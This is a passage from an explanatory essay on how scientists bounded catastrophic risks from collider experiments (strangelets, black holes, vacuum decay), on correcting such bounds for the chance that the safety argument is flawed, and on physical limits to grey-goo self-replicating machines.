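The bound is only as good as the match between the natural collisions and the artificial ones. Strangelets show this most clearly. Cosmic rays strike the bare surface of the Moon, which is rich in iron, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so the debris flies on at high speed, and a fragile strangelet would probably break up before it came to rest. In a collider the two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one lunar collision in a million, then calculated what the Moon's survival implies for RHIC:

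| Lunar collisions counted | Number over 5 billion years | Number after the allowance | Upper bound on the risk over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at that lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

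The more closely the natural collisions have to resemble the experiment, the fewer of them there are. The bound in the bottom row is 1, which excludes nothing. Jaffe and colleagues relied on the top row because they expected lower energies to produce more strangelets and considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold. That judgement is sensible but based on theory, so the argument from the Moon does not rest on observation alone.

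Dar and colleagues considered natural collisions that could produce slow strangelets. Two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet head-on in space, as the beams do in a collider. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until it became part of a new star, which it would eventually destroy in something like a supernova. They assumed that strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC's energy or above, with probability p per collision. Over 10 billion years this would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p of them on average. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy and would notice if strangelets were adding many more, which requires p to be below 10⁻¹⁹.

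RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 500 million, a year. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That wording is misleading and less clear than the annual limit, because at that limit the expected number of dangerous strangelets would reach one after 500 million years.

The same reasoning is much less reassuring for a more powerful machine. Dar and colleagues found a margin about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The smaller margin reduces the 500 million years to roughly 9,000. They recommended either improving the limits or relying more on theory.

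This argument also has a gap. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest in the walls around a collider, but decay long before a star could form. Stars would then provide no evidence about the danger from colliders. Jaffe and colleagues thanked Wagner and Adrian Kent for correspondence on this point, and Kent noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that such flaws leave the theoretical arguments intact. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone could not give a wholly satisfactory limit if people could choose the worst assumption at every step. They considered those assumptions contrived, and pointed out that finding a way around a bound does not make the disaster more likely.

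*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) later reported that RHIC's output agreed well with simple models of hot matter, in which the LHC is very unlikely to produce strangelets.

### Black holes at the LHC

In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues called significant quantum-gravity effects in any foreseeable accelerator "a pipe dream". But theorists were exploring models in which space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes far stronger at very short distances. If one of these models is right, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. In 2003 a CERN safety group said these would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes are expected to lose mass. A few physicists then questioned whether that was certain. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts these changes and describes the 1999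 claims as substantially mistaken. The changes did not make RHIC dangerous, but they show how quickly the theory behind a safety assurance can shift.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano gave a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the previous one has failed.

Any black holes a collider produced should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Hawking's original derivation of evaporation has acknowledged weaknesses, but physicists have reached the same result by several other routes. More generally, in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law would prevent these black holes from decaying.

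Any black holes made in a collider that don't evaporate should be electrically charged, because the quarks that collide to make them carry charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black hole throughout the Earth's history, and a charged object slows down as it passes through matter. The Earth could stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts, a unit that physicists also use for mass) and the Sun could stop far heavier ones, yet both have lasted for billions of years.

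**If black holes neither evaporate nor stay charged, the survival of dense stars rules out the dangerous ones.** A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth, while a slow one made by the LHC might remain inside it, so the Earth's survival is not evidence of safety in this case. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge without evaporating, but they analyzed the possibility anyway.

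How fast such a black hole would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusually strong form to the familiar one. If this crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to become dangerous than the solar system has left. If it is larger, the black hole might destroy the Earth sooner. For example, with two extra dimensions and no further distortion of space, growth could take only tens of thousands of years.

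A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, is compact enough to stop neutral black holes as well. Cosmic rays would create them there, and they would consume the star from within. Astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which could not exist if the crossover distance were greater than about 1.5 nanometres. Black holes would grow too slowly to matter if that distance were below 20 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every possible value. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a partly independent check.

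Giddings and Mangano followed the same policy as LA-602. They assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars. They also assumed that high-energy cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which make fewer of these black holes, although the evidence pointed towards protons. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Their most useful step was to separate what happens inside a microscopic black hole, which nobody knows, from how it grows large, which requires pulling in matter from distances at which well-tested physics applies.

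The review process gave more reason for suspicion than the physics did. Mangano was also one of the five people who wrote CERN's official 2008 review, four of whom worked at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of the physicist Rainer Plaga's objections. In 2010 John Ellis, another of the five, called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". A reader can check the white dwarf argument without trusting anyone at CERN, but few people have the training to do so.

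The limits also need recalculating for each more powerful machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) recalculated them for a proposed 100 TeV collider. It again used white dwarfs and neutron stars, and excluded the production of stable charged black holes.

### Why the Earth's survival is weak evidence

Hut and Rees treated our existence as evidence that no vacuum decay had occurred close enough to have reached us. An observation selection effect weakens this argument. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, imagine that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. In a large enough universe, a few planets would escape for billions of years by luck, and every observer would live on one of them. These observers would see a long, safe past even though they still faced a high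 risk of vacuum decay.

The effect also distorts the record of lesser disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes evidence about past catastrophes on Earth as either erased or heavily skewed by it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) developed this idea of an "anthropic shadow". Suppose that a large impact hits half of 100 planets and prevents intelligent life from arising on nine out of ten of those it hits. Observers will later arise on the 50 planets that escaped and on 5 of those that were hit. Only 5 of these 55 planets, or about 9%, will have an impact in their past, so observers who rely on this record will underestimate the true rate of 50%, and the underestimate will be larger for deadlier events.

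The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this is a bias. Survival is more probable if catastrophes are rare, so on ordinary Bayesian reasoning it is evidence that they are rare, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him should suspect that they meant to miss. It would be odd for him to dismiss the question just because he had to survive to ask it.

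The disagreement is about what counts as evidence. If the evidence is that this particular planet survived, it favours the safer hypothesis, but if it is only that observers exist somewhere, it shows little, because a large universe makes that nearly certain on either hypothesis. Since there is no agreed answer, it is safer to look for evidence that does not depend on one.

For strangelets and black holes, some evidence of safety does not depend on our own survival. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that every planet from Mercury to Neptune has escaped conversion for 4.6 billion years, and that astronomers see plenty of stars older than 10 billion years. We would still be here if some of the other planets or stars had collapsed, unless the collapse had sent dangerous particles our way. The same is true of the white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's argument, but not of the Earth and the Sun, whose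 survival the argument about charged black holes relies on.

Vacuum decay is harder to test, because it travels at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. If decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, with an average survival time of τ, the chance that a region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). Planets that form late are less likely to find their region intact, so the dates that observers see follow the distribution

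f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. With a τ of one billion years, a region would be about 150 times as likely to survive for 4 billion years after the Big Bang as for 9 billion. Almost all observers would then live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom used a model of planet formation to work out how surprising that would be for different values of τ, and ruled out anything below 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. They rounded this to a bound of one catastrophe per billion years.

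Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the formula works only if the catastrophe can strike a region before its planet exists. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has yet to form, so a planet's formation date is no evidence about the risk from asteroids. The objection is correct. But Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument for vacuum decay, and the objection is much weaker there, because the decay would destroy a region whether or not it contained a planet.

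To bound the risk from colliders, they used the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of at most 10⁻¹² a year. Kent replied that the review's most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only 10, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

A bound of 10⁻¹² a year comes to 10⁻¹¹ over ten years of operation. The bound for heavy nuclei from Hut and Rees's method was 2 × 10⁻²⁶, about 10¹⁵ times lower. Part of the difference comes from the cautious factor of 1,000, and the rest from not counting our own survival as evidence. Both figures are upper limits, not estimates of how likely the disaster is, so physicists who think vacuum decay at a collider is impossible can accept both.

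### What made these cases favourable

Physicists could list the steps each disaster required and look for one that would fail. To ignite the atmosphere, a reaction would have to release energy faster than it lost it, and to make strangelets, a collider would have to form something cold and dense in hot debris. When physicists didn't know a quantity, they could assume a pessimistic value and check whether the conclusion still held. This works only if people know whether a higher or lower value is worse, as they do for a reaction rate.

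The theory had also passed tests under conditions close to those in question. Where it hadn't, the gap was small enough for experiments to fill, as when physicists measured the nitrogen reactions. The theory has been tested least for vacuum decay, which depends on physics at energies no experiment has reached, so the argument there relies almost entirely on natural collisions.

Comparable events had already occurred naturally in enormous numbers, many of them in places where a disaster would have left observers on Earth alive to notice it. These events were never identical to the experiments, so physicists needed theory to justify treating them as equivalent, but theory and observation were unlikely to fail in the same way. The risk was also easier to estimate because the outcome did not depend on what people did.

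Tegmark and Bostrom state explicitly that their bound does not apply to disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology, such as engineered microorganisms or nanotechnology. The age of the stars cannot be used to bound the risk from something that nature has never made.

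## The chance that the reassuring argument is itself wrong

Physicists' limits on the probability of a collider disaster are only as reliable as the arguments behind them. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper on black holes, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A chance that small is safe to ignore if the reasoning is right, but nobody can be confident that the chance of a mistake in a long physics argument is as low as one in 10⁴⁰.

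Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from the possibility of argument failure, meaning a flaw in the theory, model or calculation behind a risk estimate.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose experts estimate in a safety report that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that their argument is sound. Their figure is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe all things considered.

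The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of X splits into two parts that cannot overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), and the other part splits in the same way. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, again at 1 in 1,000. Then

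P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that their argument had been flawed rather than sound.

If the experts had said 10⁻⁴⁰, or even zero, the answer would still be one in a million. When Bethe called the ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible", he in effect said that P(X|A) was zero, but P(X) could still be above zero. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) likewise distinguishes how sure an argument would make someone from how sure they should be after allowing for mistakes in it.

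### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three layers. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that applies it to particular bodies with particular positions and speeds, and a calculation of where those bodies will go. The theory and the model don't have to be strictly true, only adequate for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many asteroids but hopeless for electrons in atoms. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculations are correct, then

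P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The last factor needs no condition, because people can get their sums right or wrong whatever model they are using.

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated from the way the planet loses heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. He did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. But part of the error was in his model. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth, for instance by convection, the planet could be billions of years old. Convection was already well understood, so Kelvin could have found this part of the error.

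The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a clearer case of a failed model. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. The designers were experts in nuclear physics and knew that the stakes were high, but they had left out reactions involving lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel that they assumed would be inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers worked at Los Alamos, where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had finished LA-602 less than eight years before.

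Some calculation errors are very simple. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Others appear only under extreme conditions. A standard search routine in the Java programming language had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only when the routine searched very large lists.

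People who write about risk make these mistakes too. The physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticised the safety case for RHIC, but the published version gave one probability as twice its correct value. Kent corrected it in 2015, 11 years later, after a reader queried it. His correction appears to contain another slip. In it, he multiplies a bound of 1 in 100,000 by about 0.37 and gets 1 in 36,788, but the answer is roughly 1 in 270,000. Neither slip affects his conclusions.

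### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to make a rough estimate of P(not A). Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007), in *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, had found a raw rate of 6.3 in 100,000 for biomedical research. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is plausible because, according to Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011), prominent journals retract more papers than obscure ones but seem to be little better at catching flawed papers before publication. The extra retractions would then come from closer scrutiny by readers.

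The raw retraction rate has since risen about tenfold. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. But fraud may account for much of this. Ord and colleagues relied on an older count in which 62% of retractions came from unintentional errors. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* cites a later count of 2,047 retracted papers, in which error explained only 21% and misconduct 67%. Applying that 21% to the newer rate gives about 1.3 retractions for error per 10,000 papers. The true rate of serious error must be higher, because papers are retracted only when somebody notices the flaw, but we can't tell from retractions how much higher.

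Hospital data suggest how often people get simple arithmetic wrong even when they know that a life may depend on it. Studies of drug charts find errors in a median of about 5% of administrations. Between 15 and 40% of these are errors in the dose, so the dose is wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts make fewer errors because they are more careful and have more time to check, but not fewer by many orders of magnitude. They suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation.

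None of this evidence comes from physics, and they acknowledge that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) provides some evidence on this. It compares 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities with other measurements of the same quantities. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, two results would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in about 6 of every 10 million comparisons. Differences that large occurred in 2.4% of comparisons in particle physics and 2.0% in medicine. Bailey also gives an example of an unanticipated error. For the first five years of experiments at LEP, an earlier collider at CERN, physicists measuring the mass of a particle did not know that electric current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing the collider's magnetic field.

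So physicists don't seem to be much better than medical researchers at judging how wrong they might be. This doesn't mean that 2.4% of safety arguments fail, because a measurement can miss by five times its uncertainty and still be off by less than 1%, while the collider arguments have margins of many powers of ten. But in safety arguments too, errors probably become rare only slowly as they get larger. On a bell curve, differences of more than ten times the uncertainty should essentially never occur, but in particle physics they were about a sixth as common as differences of more than five times. A wider margin makes failure less likely, but perhaps by much less than people expect.

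Small error rates also add up over a long argument. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the paper in which Dar and colleagues used supernovae to limit the risk from strangelets. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. That is more than a million times the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year that the argument arrives at as an upper limit.

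The comparison is a little unfair, because most errors in a safety argument would not change its conclusion, and Kent's did not. The formula accounts for this only if both of its uncertain factors use the same definition of failure. If "not A" covers every error, P(not A) is fairly high but P(X|not A) must be very low, since few errors hide a disaster. If "not A" covers only errors that destroy the case for safety, P(not A) is much lower and P(X|not A) is higher. Someone who bases P(not A) on a count of all errors but P(X|not A) on only the worst ones will overstate the risk.

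### Kent's criticism of the RHIC bounds

In 2000, Kent argued that people can't claim a tiny upper limit on a risk unless the chance that any hypothesis behind it is false is at least as small. This is slightly too strict, because a false hypothesis doesn't always lead to disaster. In his later paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he set that problem aside and asked whether the limits would be reassuring even if they were correct.

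Adrian Kent took the published upper limits on the probability that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would destroy the Earth and multiplied each by the number of people who would die. Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, with a world population of 6 billion, allows up to 120 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues derived several limits from the Moon's survival, and the weakest that excluded anything was 10⁻⁵, which allows up to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, because people are generally averse to risk. Alvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd".

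In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how they came to write this. If a disaster at RHIC were certain, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), effectively zero. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore almost rules out a certain disaster, but it is very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

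Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism. In their revised version, they say that they do not attempt to decide what level of risk is acceptable and that they rely on the theoretical arguments. But as Kent understood it, the US government had approved RHIC based partly on the original version, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003.

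None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) also points out. Kent accepted that the risk was exactly zero if current theory was right.

He proposed a much stricter standard based on British rules for nuclear waste, which require a risk of killing about five people to stay below roughly one in a million a year. The world's population was about a billion times larger, so a consistent policy would require the annual risk of killing everyone to be well below 10⁻¹⁵. If future people count as much as living ones, and humanity could otherwise last another billion years at around its present numbers, the loss is about 10 million times greater and the limit falls to 10⁻²².

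It is hard to see how anyone could show that a new experiment meets this standard. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe given that failure, P(X|not A), would have to be below 10⁻¹¹ a year, but the argument meant to justify such confidence would already have failed. Kent answered the complaint that his standard was utopian by saying that nobody had tried very hard to meet it. He thought that further theoretical work before RHIC started, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could have lowered the limits on the risk a great deal.

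### The Large Hadron Collider inequality

Ord and colleagues combined expected deaths with argument failure in their analysis of the LHC. They took the destruction of the Earth to be at least as bad as the deaths of the 6.5 billion people then alive. If L is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, then

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ L

P(X) is at least P(X|not A) P(not A), because the other part of the formula cannot be negative. Therefore

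P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ L ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹)

For a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the right-hand side is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance that the safety argument fails is 1 in 10,000, then P(X|not A) must be below about 0.15%, or 1 in 650. The requirement changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Chance that the argument fails | Highest P(X\|not A) for 1,000 expected deaths | Highest P(X\|not A) for 1 expected death |
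|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 6.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 6,500 |

RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety case for the observation selection effect. Ord and colleagues thought that 1 in 10,000 was a generous figure for the chance that the reassuring argument fails. They also thought it too bold to put the probability of catastrophe, if the argument does fail, below 0.15% without a substantive reason. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word.

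The inequality is correct, but 0.15% may be less bold than Ord and colleagues suggest. Even if the case against black hole disasters were flawed, a disaster would still depend on speculative theories about extra dimensions. RHIC's history also supports this view, since Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the flaw and still arrived at a very low limit. But these are judgements about how plausible the disaster was to begin with, and they don't follow from a calculation of what happens inside white dwarfs. Ord and colleagues were right that somebody should have made these judgements openly.

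### Objections to the correction

The probability of disaster, P(X), is a weighted average of P(X|A), the probability if the reassuring argument is sound, and P(X|not A), the probability if it is not. Doubt about the argument therefore always moves the estimate towards P(X|not A). When P(X|A) is one in a billion, almost any reasonable value of P(X|not A) is higher, so the estimate goes up. This holds even though any single error may well be just as likely to have made the experts overestimate the danger as underestimate it. By the same logic, someone who claims to have proved that disaster is 99.9999% certain should lower that figure to allow for mistakes.

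A second worry is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, so we have no reason to think dropping it is more dangerous than holding on to it, and the two remote risks cancel out. This seems right for pencils. But physicists had described specific ways in which switching on a collider might cause a disaster, and nobody had described comparable ways in which leaving it off might. For cases in between, someone has to judge, without help from the formula, whether a proposed mechanism is plausible enough to count.

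Their own argument could be wrong too, as they acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their example then becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still about 100 times the experts' figure. Even heavy doubt about the correction removes only a factor of ten from it.

The formula's weakest point is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to have much idea what it should be. In their first example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, so P(X) could be anywhere from about one in a billion to one in a thousand as P(X|not A) ranges from 0 to 1. The figure of "one in a million" is therefore an illustration, not a corrected estimate of any actual risk. The formula is more useful for showing how much the result depends on a quantity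 that safety reports usually leave out.

### Why a second argument helps

Experts can reduce the chance that their reassurance is wrong by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano built their case about black holes this way, and Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any of its parts.

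But arguments are rarely fully independent. If both rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the probability that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than simple multiplication gives. Jaffe and colleagues said that several independent theoretical arguments would have to be wrong at once for RHIC to cause a catastrophe, and that observations of the Moon and stars gave further support. But the limits from those observations also rely on theory, so Kent did not count them as independent.

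People can also look for flaws deliberately. Kent recommends assigning one team to make the case for safety and another to attack it. Ord and colleagues recommend this too, and suggest having other people repeat the calculations independently and having experts check whether their theory also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely.

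### When the estimate is already high

Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters much less for larger risks. If the correction adds 0.001 percentage points, an estimate of 0.001% doubles to 0.002%, while an estimate of 10% becomes 10.001%. *Probing the Improbable* is therefore mainly relevant to people who claim that a risk is extremely small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point in reply to critics who complain that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything. It argues that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are very far from tiny.

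But an estimate of 10% is safe from correction only if the argument behind it is fairly reliable. Suppose instead that an argument has an even chance of being unsound, and that if it is, the risk is 1%. The estimate then falls from 10% to

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

or 5.5%. If the risk given a flawed argument were 30%, the estimate would rise to 20%. With an argument this uncertain, the correction can go either way, and most of the work lies in deciding what to believe if the argument is wrong.

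## Self-replicating machines and mirror bacteria, reasoned about before they exist

When physicists argued about the Brookhaven collider, it already had drawings, a beam energy and a planned starting date. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world, but nobody had a design for one then, and nobody has one now. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest to raise this concern, in a 1972 lecture. But Drexler also had a method for reasoning about machines that nobody can yet build.

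### What physical law permits

Drexler called the method exploratory engineering. He would pick a task, such as holding a molecule in place until it bonds, and imagine a machine made only of parts whose behaviour established physics can predict. Then he calculated how well it would work, using pessimistic values where he was unsure. The machine did not have to be the best possible or buildable with existing tools. If the calculation shows that the machine would work, physical law permits one at least that good.

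One of Drexler's designs was a molecular arm of 4 million atoms that could carry out about a million placements per second. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated that a replicator with two of these arms and a simple computer would need about 70 million atoms. If every placement added one atom, the arms could build a copy in 35 seconds. Freitas allowed about 100 seconds. Drexler estimated that a more general manufacturing system would take about 1,000 seconds to make its own mass.

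Exploratory engineering has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach orbit, and 54 years later one carried Sputnik there. But he could not have learned from his equations that the rocket would start out as a missile, or that anyone would pay for it. The method shows that a machine is physically possible, not that people will find a way to build it and then do so. It also gives little indication of how the machine would behave outside the conditions assumed in the calculation. For example, an arm that works on purified chemicals in a sealed chamber may not work in mud.

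A safety argument also needs an upper limit on the danger. LA-602, the Los Alamos report on burning air, provided one, because the physicists exaggerated the danger and still found that the air would not burn. Drexler was pessimistic about performance, so his results are only lower limits on what machines could do. They don't rule out a faster or more efficient machine than the one he modelled.

### The arithmetic of grey goo

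Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People soon called this the grey goo problem. The speed comes from repeated doubling. Suppose one replicator has a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and doubles every 1,000 seconds. Living things contain about 550 gigatonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, so the number of doublings needed to match that mass is

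log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵) = log₂(5.5 × 10²⁹) ≈ 99

which takes 99,000 seconds, or about 27 hours. The result hardly depends on the amount of carbon. Freitas used an estimate twice as large, which adds one doubling, or 17 minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to bacteria. A bacterium also has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, and Freitas notes that the fastest-growing bacteria double every 900 to 1,200 seconds. At that rate, a single bacterium could match the mass of all life on Earth in about a day. This hasn't happened in billions of years because bacteria run out of food and other organisms kill them. The grey goo scenario is therefore frightening because it assumes that nothing stops the machines from replicating.

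Freitas looked for limits on how fast self-replicating machines could spread. He first calculated how fast his smaller replicators could multiply if they were spread evenly over the Earth and nothing slowed them down. If they copied themselves about every 100 seconds, they would convert the living world into more replicators in about two hours. He then considered which resources they would run short of.

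Self-replicating machines could not run on rock, because its natural radioactivity provides hundreds of billions of times less power per cubic metre than their designs require. Living matter is a much better source, since it supplies both carbon and fuel. But the machines might not be able to convert all of it, because diamond-like machinery stores more energy than the flesh and wood it would be made from.

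A shortage of sulphur could slow replication. The designs that Freitas examined were about 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2%, so collecting enough for a copy might take up to 41 times as long. At that rate, the 27 hours would become about 47 days. But this limit applies only to those designs, and a designer who knew about it would try to use less sulphur.

Replicators also have to travel, so distance would slow an accident much more than a well-organised attack. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site, but 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites.

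### Waste heat

The limit that Freitas relied on most was heat. Machines that make and break strong chemical bonds warm their surroundings, and he used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram built. The last doubling would then release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster when it is hotter. In Freitas's simplified model, a planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. The last doubling must therefore take at least

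5 × 10²³ J ÷ 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 19 months. Freitas rounds this to 20 months and gives it as the time for the whole conversion. By his own reasoning, though, the earlier doublings that heat also slows would take about as long again.

These times depend heavily on how wasteful the machines are and how hot they can let the planet become:

| Waste heat per kilogram built | Last doubling, if the Earth warms by 4°C | Last doubling, if the surface reaches the boiling point of water |
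|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close, and that early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than plants, which use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. This seems reasonable, but the figure of 100 came from designs in which saving energy was not a main aim. Assuming high energy use is cautious when showing that a factory would work, but a cautious argument that the world is safe would assume the lowest energy use that physics allows.

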